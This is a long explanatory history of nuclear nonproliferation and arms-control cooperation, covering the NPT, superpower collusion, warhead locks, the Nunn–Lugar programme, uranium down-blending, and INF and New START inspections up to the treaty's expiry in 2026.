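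The silence about American weapons in Europe worked as long as both sides wanted it to. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) recounts that after the Cold War, once Moscow had withdrawn its own weapons from Eastern Europe, it began to demand that every nuclear state bring its weapons home. In April 2015, at a conference of the treaty's members, Russia accused NATO of violating the treaty by training pilots from non-nuclear countries to use American nuclear weapons. In 2023 Russia announced that it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus and cited NATO's arrangements as justification.

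### What the other countries objected to

The NPT recognises as nuclear states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty also requires its members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

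A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice. American officials warned during the negotiations that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and quickly build a bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). This is the breakout problem again, although a country that must build its enrichment plants under inspection gives its rivals some warning.

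The non-nuclear states complained that the treaty gave five countries a permanent privilege. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, Burr describes this discrimination as the central problem American officials had to solve to win support. India, with a nuclear-armed China on its border, refused to join. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, and Australia's prime minister wanted to keep the option of a bomb. A chapter on "problem countries" in a declassified State Department document from the period lists Australia, Brazil, West Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania and Yugoslavia. Five of the nine were American allies, and only Romania belonged to the Warsaw Pact.

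Mexico proposed amendments to the draft NPT that would turn vague promises about civilian technology and disarmament into treaty obligations, and the superpowers accepted weaker versions of them. The disarmament clause has no deadline, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for almost two decades after the treaty came into force, which strengthened the complaint that the superpowers were not disarming. In 1995 the members nevertheless extended the treaty indefinitely.

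The objection is fair, but it doesn't follow that the treaty was a bad deal for the countries that made it. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either, and most such countries had no other way to be confident of this.

### The suppliers' group and the warning about South Africa

India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 showed a gap in the nonproliferation system. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used American heavy water. India had not joined the NPT, and it described the explosion as peaceful.

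Seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its rules in 1978. Under these rules, members should sell listed nuclear equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if the buyer accepts international inspections. They should also show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, because the same plants can make material for bombs. Soviet participation mattered because a buyer refused by one bloc might otherwise have bought from the other. At the time, the United States' worst disputes over nuclear exports were with its allies, over West German sales to Brazil and French sales to Pakistan.

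In August 1977 a Soviet diplomat brought President Carter a message from Brezhnev that Soviet satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the finding, and the United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressed the South African government, which assured Carter later that month that it did not intend to test a nuclear weapon. South Africa abandoned the site but continued its programme in secret and eventually built six bombs. It dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991.

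Carter and Brezhnev were already quarrelling about human rights and missile limits when Brezhnev warned him about South Africa. Carter could check the claim with American satellites, so he did not have to trust Brezhnev. Moscow also gave up little by sending the warning, because South Africa was an enemy of its African allies and Western governments had to persuade South Africa to stop.

### Coe and Vaynman on collusion

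*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the superpowers have to collude to coerce the countries most determined to get nuclear weapons, but can manage this only if most countries comply with the NPT voluntarily. The paper therefore considers two popular explanations of why most countries have no nuclear weapons incomplete. One is that the NPT is a bargain that non-nuclear states join willingly for its benefits, and the other is that it is a cartel through which the nuclear states force everyone else to go without nuclear weapons.

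A made-up example shows why joint pressure and voluntary restraint are both needed. Suppose 20 countries could build a bomb, and each superpower would lose 2 units of value for every country that did. A superpower acting alone would have to give up 3 units to stop one country, because the target could turn to the other superpower for help. If both applied pressure, each would give up only 1, so they would gain by acting together but not by acting alone. If neither can give up more than 5 units, they can coerce only five countries, and the other 15 must stay out by choice. Those countries are more likely to do so if they expect the superpowers to stop their neighbours.

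Collusion also protected each superpower from exploitation by the other. If the United States had forced West Germany to forgo the bomb while the Soviet Union armed its own allies, the United States would have lost influence in West Germany and faced more Soviet-aligned nuclear states. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' interest in collusion to their experience with their own allies. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. The Soviet Union promised to help China build a bomb but withdrew its help when the two fell out, and China tested one anyway in 1964.

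An agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons needs less trust than a limit on the partners' own weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up the option of arming their allies without giving up any of their own warheads. An ally's bomb programme would also have taken years and required reactors or enrichment plants, so the other superpower would probably have had time to respond in kind. Third countries faced most of the trade-off between transparency and security, because IAEA inspectors visited West German and Japanese reactors and not American or Soviet missile bases.

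Historians have questioned parts of the theory. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Moscow's fear of West Germany and to the growing equality of the two arsenals, which forced both superpowers to accept the status quo in Europe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

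Nuti's explanation fits the negotiations of 1964–66 very well, since they were mainly about Germany. It explains less well why the superpowers kept cooperating over nuclear exports and South Africa once the German question was settled. Coe and Vaynman explain that later cooperation better, but the superpowers' collusion had clear limits. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Pakistan tested its bombs in 1998.

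Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or obey the treaty, and concluded that the system had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found. More than 30 countries have explored building a bomb, and nine now have one. That is encouraging compared with the 25 Kennedy feared, but it does not prove that the treaty worked. Some countries may have had little use for a bomb, and American promises to defend allies such as Japan gave others less reason to build one.

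### Is rivalry eroding the cooperation?

The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that Russia and China once supported pressure on Iran and North Korea but now obstruct it. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and voted for UN sanctions on North Korea. Russia has since used weapons from both countries in Ukraine. China now imports more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020, and since 2018 it has called for easing sanctions on North Korea.

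Russia blocked agreement at the NPT's 2022 review conference, and in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. When European governments restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise them. The United States has contributed to the decline too. It left the Iran agreement in 2018 while Iran was still complying, and it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

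The collusion theory predicts something like this. A great power loses little by coercing a third country it wants nothing from, but Russia now needs North Korean ammunition, much as the United States once needed Pakistan for its border with Afghanistan. The Quincy Institute argues that Moscow and Beijing are short-sighted, because indulging Iran and North Korea could encourage Poland, South Korea or Japan to seek nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center at Harvard also sees growing hostility among the nuclear powers as a strain on the NPT.

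The Quincy Institute's argument about interests is sound, but it concerns a danger years away, while Russia needs shells now. McDonnell found in three early Cold War cases that nuclear cooperation between great powers tends to last when leaders think about the long term, when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other and when cheating is hard to hide. A government at war is unlikely to think about the long term. The decline is only partial, since neither Russia nor China has left the NPT or openly given another country a bomb.

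### Locks for a rival's warheads

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. Later versions are electronic and sit deep inside the weapon, so that a thief can't easily bypass them. They also limit the number of guesses. A six-digit code has a million combinations, so if a lock disables the weapon after ten wrong attempts, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it.

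The United States developed these locks because of its weapons in Europe. In 1960 a group from Congress visited a base where German aircraft were loaded with American nuclear bombs, with a single American sentry to stop anyone from taking off. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was with the group, helped promote the locks, and Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

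American officials realised that they would be safer if Soviet weapons also had locks, because a rogue Soviet officer with a missile was as dangerous to the United States as a rogue NATO officer. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear of them. He explained what they did but not how to build them. The Soviet Union later built its own locks.

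In the 1990s Chinese scientists asked the American laboratories about warhead locks, but the US government would not share the technology. A useful lock has to fit the weapon's electrical design, so American advisers would have needed to know something about Chinese warheads. The Chinese could have learned something about American warheads in turn, and might also have learned how to defeat an American lock. A country receiving a foreign lock may also worry that it contains a hidden way to disable the weapon.

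In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that the technology's complexity and the trust between the two sides together explain much of why some attempts succeeded and others failed. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sharing complex technology requires engineers to work together for a long time, because much of what they know isn't written down, and each side risks exposing secrets in the process. Hatz notes that researchers have drawn on this finding for AI safety.

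The finding is plausible, but the cases are few and differ in other ways. Russia needed American money in the 1990s, and China did not. A government may also refuse for reasons other than secrecy. For example, locks give leaders more confidence in their control of nuclear weapons, which may make them more willing to move the weapons around or keep them ready for use.

The American and Chinese weapons laboratories had other contacts. In 1979 Agnew had dinner in Washington with a Chinese physicist, without knowing that he had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. After leaving Los Alamos, where he had been director, Agnew became the first Westerner to visit the Lop Nur test site. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that Agnew collected rock samples there with his hosts' permission and gave them to American colleagues.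 The samples had intelligence value because knowing how the local rock carried the shock of an explosion would help the Americans estimate the size of Chinese tests.

Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thinks cooperation helped to make China a responsible nuclear power, with better protection for its nuclear materials. He disputes the common American belief that China built its arsenal mainly by stealing secrets. That belief nevertheless led to the end of contacts between the weapons laboratories in the late 1990s, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but official cooperation has since lapsed. NTI (2026) reports co-hosting unofficial talks there in July to keep experts in touch.

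### The Nunn–Lugar programme

In August 1991 plotters in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev and, for a few days, separated him from the equipment he would have used to order a nuclear strike. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons. Its soldiers and scientists were losing their pay, and some guards had left their posts to look for food.

An early proposal to spend a billion dollars on the problem failed in Congress because voters disliked the idea of aid to Moscow. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, then won support for $400 million from the defence budget. President George H. W. Bush signed the law in December 1991. It paid for several kinds of work:

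- Contractors cut up missiles, submarines and bombers, and blew up missile silos.
- Russia received safer railway wagons and containers for moving warheads, and fences and alarms for the places where it stored them.
- The United States helped to build a fortified store for plutonium in the Urals and a plant for destroying nerve gas at Shchuchye.
- Together with European countries and Japan, it gave grants to weapons scientists who moved to civilian research.

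By 2012 the programme had deactivated about 7,600 strategic warheads and destroyed about 900 land-based long-range missiles, nearly 700 submarine-launched missiles and 33 submarines. Deactivating a warhead meant removing it from its missile. Russia dismantled warheads itself, and American officials could not watch.

These totals overstate what American money achieved, because Russia had already promised many of the cuts in a 1991 arms treaty. But Russia could not easily afford to make them. The Pentagon spent roughly $8 billion over twenty years, about a tenth of one per cent of its budget, and the Energy and State departments spent billions more.

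The programme also helped the two countries stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited more than 3,000 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Washington and Moscow both wanted the weapons back in Russia, and by the end of 1996 all three countries had sent them there in return for money, reactor fuel and promises to respect their borders. Russia broke its promise to Ukraine in 2014, and other countries may now be less willing to accept a similar offer.

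Western grants to Russian scientists seem to have helped. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists for a 2005 article, and a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Those with Western grants were less willing. But the grants may have gone to scientists who already liked working with the West, and those who said they would consider working abroad might not have emigrated.

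### Getting into the sites

A 1992 agreement between the United States and Russia allowed American auditors to check how Russia used the equipment and exempted American contractors from Russian taxes and lawsuits. The United States mostly sent goods and services instead of cash, often through American companies. This reassured Congress, but Russians complained that much of the money never left the United States.

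Destroying missiles was easier than securing warheads, because satellites had long been photographing the silos. Warhead stores were far more sensitive, because improving their security required a survey of fences, guards and weak points that would also be useful to a saboteur or military planner. The Russian defence ministry at first kept Americans out of these sites and accepted fences and sensors to install itself, but the work went slowly.

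The two sides eventually agreed on a few visits to each site, to plan the work and to confirm that contractors had finished it. Elsewhere the Americans paid based on photographs and signed statements. A 2005 summit between Presidents Bush and Putin sped up the work. Russia never opened its warhead assembly plants.

These arrangements could be loose because inspectors only had to check, for example, that a fence was in place, not prove that Russia had no hidden warheads. If Russia misused some equipment, the United States lost money but was no easier to attack. It did lose money when it spent about $95 million on a plant to dispose of old rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel for space launches.

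American critics made a more serious objection, that aid for dismantling old missiles left Russia with more of its own money for new ones. Russia did continue to build missiles, but the United States was paying mostly for work that Moscow would otherwise have postponed, so Russia probably saved less than it received in aid. Congress also attached conditions about Russia's wider conduct. In 2002 new projects stopped for months because the Bush administration would not certify that Russia was obeying its chemical and biological weapons treaties, even though that dispute did not make a stolen warhead any less dangerous.

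### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

In October 1991 the American physicist Thomas Neff proposed in a newspaper article that the United States buy Soviet weapons uranium and use it in power stations. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in February 1993 covering 500 tonnes over twenty years, enough for about 20,000 warheads.

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that drives a nuclear chain reaction. Bombs need uranium with about 90%, while most reactors use 3 to 5%. Russian plants mixed each tonne of weapons uranium with about 30 tonnes of less enriched uranium to produce fuel of about 4.4%. The fuel then went to the United States, where anyone who wanted to turn it back into bomb material would have had to enrich it again.

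American monitors visited the Russian plants and used instruments to measure the uranium passing through the pipes. They could confirm that weapons-grade uranium went in and reactor fuel came out. They did not see the warheads, so they could not prove that a particular batch had come from one. This gap was small because Russia's stockpile still shrank by 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, wherever that uranium had been stored.

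Russian officials estimated that Russia earned about $17 billion, and the fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of the period. The deal survived price disputes, the Kosovo war of 1999 and Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008. The last shipment reached Baltimore on schedule in December 2013. Unlike Nunn–Lugar, the deal did not require Russia to accept charity, and either side would have lost money by stopping early.

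### Why Russia ended the programme

Russia announced in October 2012 that it would not renew the agreement behind Nunn–Lugar on the existing terms. In June 2013 Russia and the United States replaced it with a narrower one, which ended the Pentagon's work on Russian missiles and chemical weapons but allowed some work on securing nuclear material. Relations collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and that December Russian officials told the Americans that they would accept almost no further help inside Russia.

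Suspicion of spying was real, and the nature of the security surveys shows it had some basis. But it cannot explain why the programme ended, because Russian officers had been just as suspicious twenty years earlier, in 1992, when they let the Americans in.

Russia's finances changed much more. Its economy, measured in dollars, was about ten times as large in 2012 as in 1999, mainly because of high oil prices. Suppose Moscow rated the risk to its secrets at 4 throughout, and the value of American help at 10 in the 1990s. Accepting the help would have made sense. Once Russia could pay for its own fences and the help was worth only 3, the same risk would justify refusing it. Russian officials also disliked being treated as aid recipients, and Russia had already announced in 2010 that it would leave the centre that gave grants to scientists.

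In June 2013, Russia could afford to pay for its own security, but it still agreed to continue some joint work with the United States. It stopped that work after annexing Crimea, when the United States imposed sanctions and Congress was also turning against cooperation. The timing suggests that Russia's economic recovery ended the aid to its military and that the dispute over Ukraine ended most of the rest.

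In October 2016 Putin openly tied plutonium disposal to wider political disputes. He suspended an agreement under which Russia and the United States were each to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. He said Russia would resume it if the United States lifted sanctions, paid compensation for them and reduced its forces in NATO's newer member states.

Cooperation in other countries lasted longer. In September 2016, two and a half years after seizing Crimea, Russia took back the last weapons-usable uranium from a research reactor in Poland in an operation the United States helped organise. In 2018 American and Chinese experts removed similar material from a Chinese-built reactor in Nigeria, and a Russian aircraft carried it to China. None of the three powers had to admit a rival's inspectors to its military sites.

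## Inspected nuclear limits: the INF Treaty and New START

Khrushchev refused to admit American inspectors to his missile bases in 1963, and his successors also refused for more than twenty years. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to inspections in December 1987, when he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. American officers inspected Soviet or Russian nuclear sites, and their counterparts inspected American ones, from 1988 until 2020, under one treaty or another and with one short gap. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

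### Why Gorbachev agreed

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any capital in Western Europe but could not reach most of the United States. NATO responded with a plan to station 572 new American missiles in Europe from 1983. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this kind.

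Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, had talked Reagan into the offer. He cites it as an example of a hawkish administration having to appear interested in arms control before Congress would pay for new weapons. The offer would have required Moscow to destroy missiles it had already built in return for the United States cancelling missiles that had not yet reached Europe. Moscow refused, and its negotiators walked out in November 1983 when the first American missiles arrived.

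Gorbachev accepted much the same terms four years later. By then one of the American missiles, the Pershing II, could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes of launch. The SS-20 posed no similar threat to Washington, so a ban on both types protected Soviet territory more than American territory. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West while he reformed the economy.

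At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev insisted on linking any deal on medium-range missiles to limits on Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, which Reagan refused to accept. Gorbachev dropped this condition in February 1987, and the two governments finished the INF Treaty before the end of the year.

Inspections had also become less of an obstacle. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign officers inspect large military exercises in Europe, and Soviet officials then said they could accept very intrusive checks on missiles. This made some Americans nervous, because the United States had been asking for the right to visit almost any suspicious site at short notice. The same right would have let Soviet inspectors into American intelligence facilities and private weapons plants. The United States withdrew the demand in August 1987, and the treaty confined inspectors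 mainly to sites on an agreed list.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned every land-based missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. By the deadline in June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Crews burned the motors, crushed the missiles or blew them up. Each side could remove and keep the nuclear devices first, so the treaty did not reduce either country's stock of bomb material.

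A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling because a single missile proves a violation. Under a ceiling of 100 missiles, an inspector who sees one still has to find out whether the country has more than 100.

In the summer of 1988 inspectors counted the missiles each side had declared. They later watched crews destroy the missiles and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. Until 2001 they could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end.

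Up to 30 American inspectors kept watch day and night outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The factory made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, but its first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Satellites could not show which missile was inside a closed canister, so the Americans measured vehicles as they left and X-rayed part of each large canister. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent some missiles out without letting the Americans scan them, because the two sides had not agreed on how to use the X-ray machine without exposing too much of the design. The two governments resolved the dispute within weeks. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah that had made Pershing motors.

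### The dispute over the 9M729

The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to later American statements, Russia began flight-testing a new land-based cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013, publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and named the missile in 2017, after Russia had begun to deploy it.

In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had disguised the programme. The treaty let a country test a medium-range cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 this way at ranges well over 500 kilometres, then tested it from a mobile launcher at ranges below 500. Each test could look legal by itself, but Coats said that together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile of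 forbidden range.

Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. It displayed the launcher and a canister near Moscow in January 2019, but the United States did not attend because a static display reveals little about a missile's range. Washington did not publish its test data, so outsiders could not fully check the accusation. NATO governments still accepted it, and the Dutch government said its own intelligence supported it.

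Inspections ended in 2001, but continuing them would probably not have prevented the violation. Inspectors could visit sites that the two countries had listed under the treaty. The permanent American team was at Votkinsk, while a different organisation designed the 9M729 in Yekaterinburg. Inspectors were very good at confirming that old missiles were gone, but looking for new ones was mostly a job for intelligence agencies.

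Russia made three main counter-charges:

- The United States used target missiles with medium-range characteristics to test its missile defences.
- American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a land-based cruise missile.
- The launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

The first two were weak, because the treaty allowed missiles for research on missile defence, and drones, unlike cruise missiles, return to base. The third deserved a better answer than Washington's, which was that the launchers in Romania lacked the equipment to fire a Tomahawk. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk on land from a launcher of the same family. The test didn't prove that the Romanian base had violated the treaty, but it showed why Russian planners worried about it. Visits could have helped, and in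 early 2022 Washington offered to discuss letting Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks at such bases if the United States could visit Russian bases in return.

Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the treaty as unfair after the military balance changed, though he does not excuse secret cheating. By the 2000s several countries near Russia, including China, India, Pakistan and Iran, had missiles of the kind the treaty barred Russia from having. In 2007 Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to join the ban, but none with a large missile force did.

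China had the most to lose by joining. Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the INF Treaty if China were a party. Chinese commanders relied on these missiles to threaten American bases and ships around Taiwan. The United States could put missiles on ships and aircraft, but it could not match China's land-based ones without leaving the treaty.

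President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw the United States from the INF Treaty, citing Russian cheating and China's build-up. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

Russia's violation gave the United States a solid legal reason to leave the INF Treaty, but the military reason had more to do with China. General Paul Selva, the second-highest American officer, had told the Senate in 2017 that the few missiles Russia had deployed did not give it an advantage in Europe, given what it already had at sea and in the air. The United States could have stayed in the treaty and increased the pressure on Russia, as it had over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but then it could not have deployed the banned missiles in Asia. In April 2024 the US Army brought a medium-range missile launcher to the Philippines. Russia fired a new medium-range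 missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro that November, and in August 2025 it ended its voluntary moratorium on deploying such weapons.

### New START's limits

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010. The name refers to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which had expired the previous December. New START's limits took effect in February 2018. The table compares these limits with the first totals the two governments declared and with Russia's totals for March 2022. The first totals come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, and the 2022 totals come from the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

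| | Limit | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,474 |
| Deployed long-range missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 526 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 761 |

American critics said in 2010 that Russia would reduce its forces with or without a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The table partly supports this claim, since Russia was already below two of the three limits. But the treaty kept Russia from exceeding the limits later, when it had more money and new missiles.

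New START's limits left out many nuclear weapons. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Stored warheads and short-range weapons did not count at all. Both sides could therefore exceed the limits by moving stored warheads onto missiles with room for more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* notes that the United States was not at a disadvantage, because it had more launchers to load this way.

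Missile defence could have stopped the negotiations, as it had in Reykjavik. In April 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed to discuss it separately. The treaty's preamble acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons affect each other, but it imposed no limit on American defences. In statements that did not bind the other government, Russia said it might withdraw if those defences threatened its missiles, and the United States said it would go on building them.

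The treaty did contain one small restriction, which barred both sides from converting offensive missile silos into interceptor silos, or the reverse. Russia feared that the United States might fill silos with interceptors and later swap in offensive missiles. American officials gave up little, because they considered building new silos cheaper than converting old ones.

### How inspectors counted warheads

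Like SALT II, the 1991 treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, because satellites could not count the warheads on board. New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* calls the more significant of its improvements. The procedure below comes from the Congressional Research Service and the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol*.

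1. A team flew to an agreed airport at short notice. Within four hours of landing, its leader named the base it wanted to inspect, and the host had to stop moving missiles in and out.
2. At the base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile.
3. They read the missile's unique identifying number. If it was in a silo, they checked the silo's position with a satellite receiver that the host supplied and that they had already tested at known points.
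4. The host showed them the front of the missile with the warheads under covers. The covers could hide the design, but they had to let inspectors count what was underneath.
5. If the host said that an object on the missile was not a warhead, the inspectors could ask for a neutron test.
6. The team leader and an escort recorded the results, including any question they had not settled.

Neutron detectors can pick up the neutrons that plutonium in a warhead gives off. The hosts first measured natural background radiation twice and took the average, B. An object passed if its own average reading was no higher than B + 4√B. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. Random variation alone would put a harmless object over the limit only about once in tens of thousands of tests. The hosts used the test only on objects they had declared not to be warheads, so it revealed nothing about the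 real ones.

The annex also restricted the equipment inspectors carried. They could not use their own phones or computers at the site. Escorts took all the photographs with the host's camera, and the host could impound any equipment that looked usable for another purpose. Each side could buy or examine a sample of the other's neutron detector and partly take one apart. These rules let inspectors learn how many warheads were on a missile without learning much else, which is why both militaries could accept them despite the transparency–security trade-off.

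Inspectors could look at only a small share of the missiles, but they chose which ones, so inspections were good at catching violations large enough to matter. Each side had 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots and repair plants. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors choose one missile at random on each of the ten visits to bases. They have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in a year and 96% in three years. If the country cheats on only one missile in a hundred, the chance falls to about 10% a year, but a few extra warheads would make little difference to an arsenal of 1,550.

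In New START's first year, each side used all 18 of its inspections, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They had to tell each other, for example, when a bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. The Federation of American Scientists counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications after about nine years. No more inspections took place, but the notifications passed 25,000 before Russia stopped sending them in 2023.

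### Crimea in 2014 and Ukraine in 2022

In March 2014, as Russia was annexing Crimea, an unnamed Russian defence official told news agencies that Moscow might suspend New START inspections. The United States cut off most military contacts with Russia, but the inspections continued, and both countries met the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline.

Both governments still had something to gain from New START in 2014. The United States had many more launchers to remove than Russia did, and Russia would have lost those cuts by ending the treaty. Washington valued a regular look at a Russian force that was replacing most of its missiles. The West was also responding to the annexation of Crimea mainly with sanctions, and American weapons were not killing Russian soldiers.

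New START's initial ten-year term was due to end in February 2021. The Trump administration wanted a new agreement that covered China and every type of Russian nuclear weapon, and it failed to negotiate a short extension in 2020. Some analysts thought Washington should let the treaty lapse because Russia wanted to limit American forces and would make concessions to get a replacement. President Biden agreed to the full five-year extension two days before the deadline. One of his officials said the treaty made even more sense when relations were adversarial.

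The two countries had already halted inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and had not resumed them when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Restarting inspections in a crisis is harder than continuing them, because a government has to make a visible decision to admit inspectors from a country that is arming its enemy, instead of simply letting them continue.

In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit inspectors, saying Western flight and visa restrictions would stop its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Washington denied this. Moscow then postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in violation, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) recounts. On 21 February Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation.

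Besides flights, Putin cited the December 2022 Ukrainian drone strikes on Engels air base, where Russia keeps nuclear bombers. He accused the West of helping with the strikes and called it absurd to let Americans inspect such bases at the same time. There was no public evidence that treaty inspections had helped Ukraine, which could find a large airfield without them. But the fear that they might help was more plausible than it would have been in 2014, because the United States was now giving intelligence to a country at war with Russia.

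Inspections probably also gave Russia leverage, because the United States learned more from them than Russia did. The US government publishes much more about its nuclear forces than Russia does. By 2022 Russia had also obtained the American reductions it wanted. It could punish the United States by keeping inspectors out, while Putin's promise to respect the limits preserved most of what Russia still got from the treaty.

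In June 2023 the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension legally invalid and said Russia was therefore still bound by the treaty and violating it. The United States also stopped sending Russia most of the treaty's notifications. The two countries still notified each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

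The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the State Department found no breach of the main limits in its 2023 report. The department was less sure in its January 2025 report, which said Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. The two reports show how inspections and limits depend on each other. American satellites could still count Russian silos and submarines, but without on-site inspections Washington could no longer tell whether a missile carried three warheads or four.

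### Expiry and Putin's offer

New START allowed only one extension, so it had to end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to bring back inspections. In October Trump told reporters the offer sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no agreement.

The limits lapsed, but accounts of Trump's final answer differ. Gulf Today (2026) reports that he did not respond. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says he turned the offer down, and that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China. The accounts may differ only in wording, since a government can reject an offer by letting the deadline pass.

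The case against accepting one more year of limits was that they might have constrained the United States while China built up its forces. This concern had some basis, but another year would have done little harm, because moving many stored warheads onto missiles would have taken time anyway and Washington could have used the year to negotiate. The case for accepting was also weaker than it looked, because the United States would have had no inspectors to confirm Russia's compliance. Some had once expected Moscow to make concessions for a replacement treaty. They have so far been wrong, and ten months after the expiry the two countries had not opened negotiations.

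The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) says New START's expiry removed all caps on the two largest arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because Reagan abandoned the SALT II ceilings in 1986 and the first START treaty did not come into force until 1994. In those years, however, the two governments were negotiating cuts, and they signed one treaty while still working on the next.

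### Parity among three

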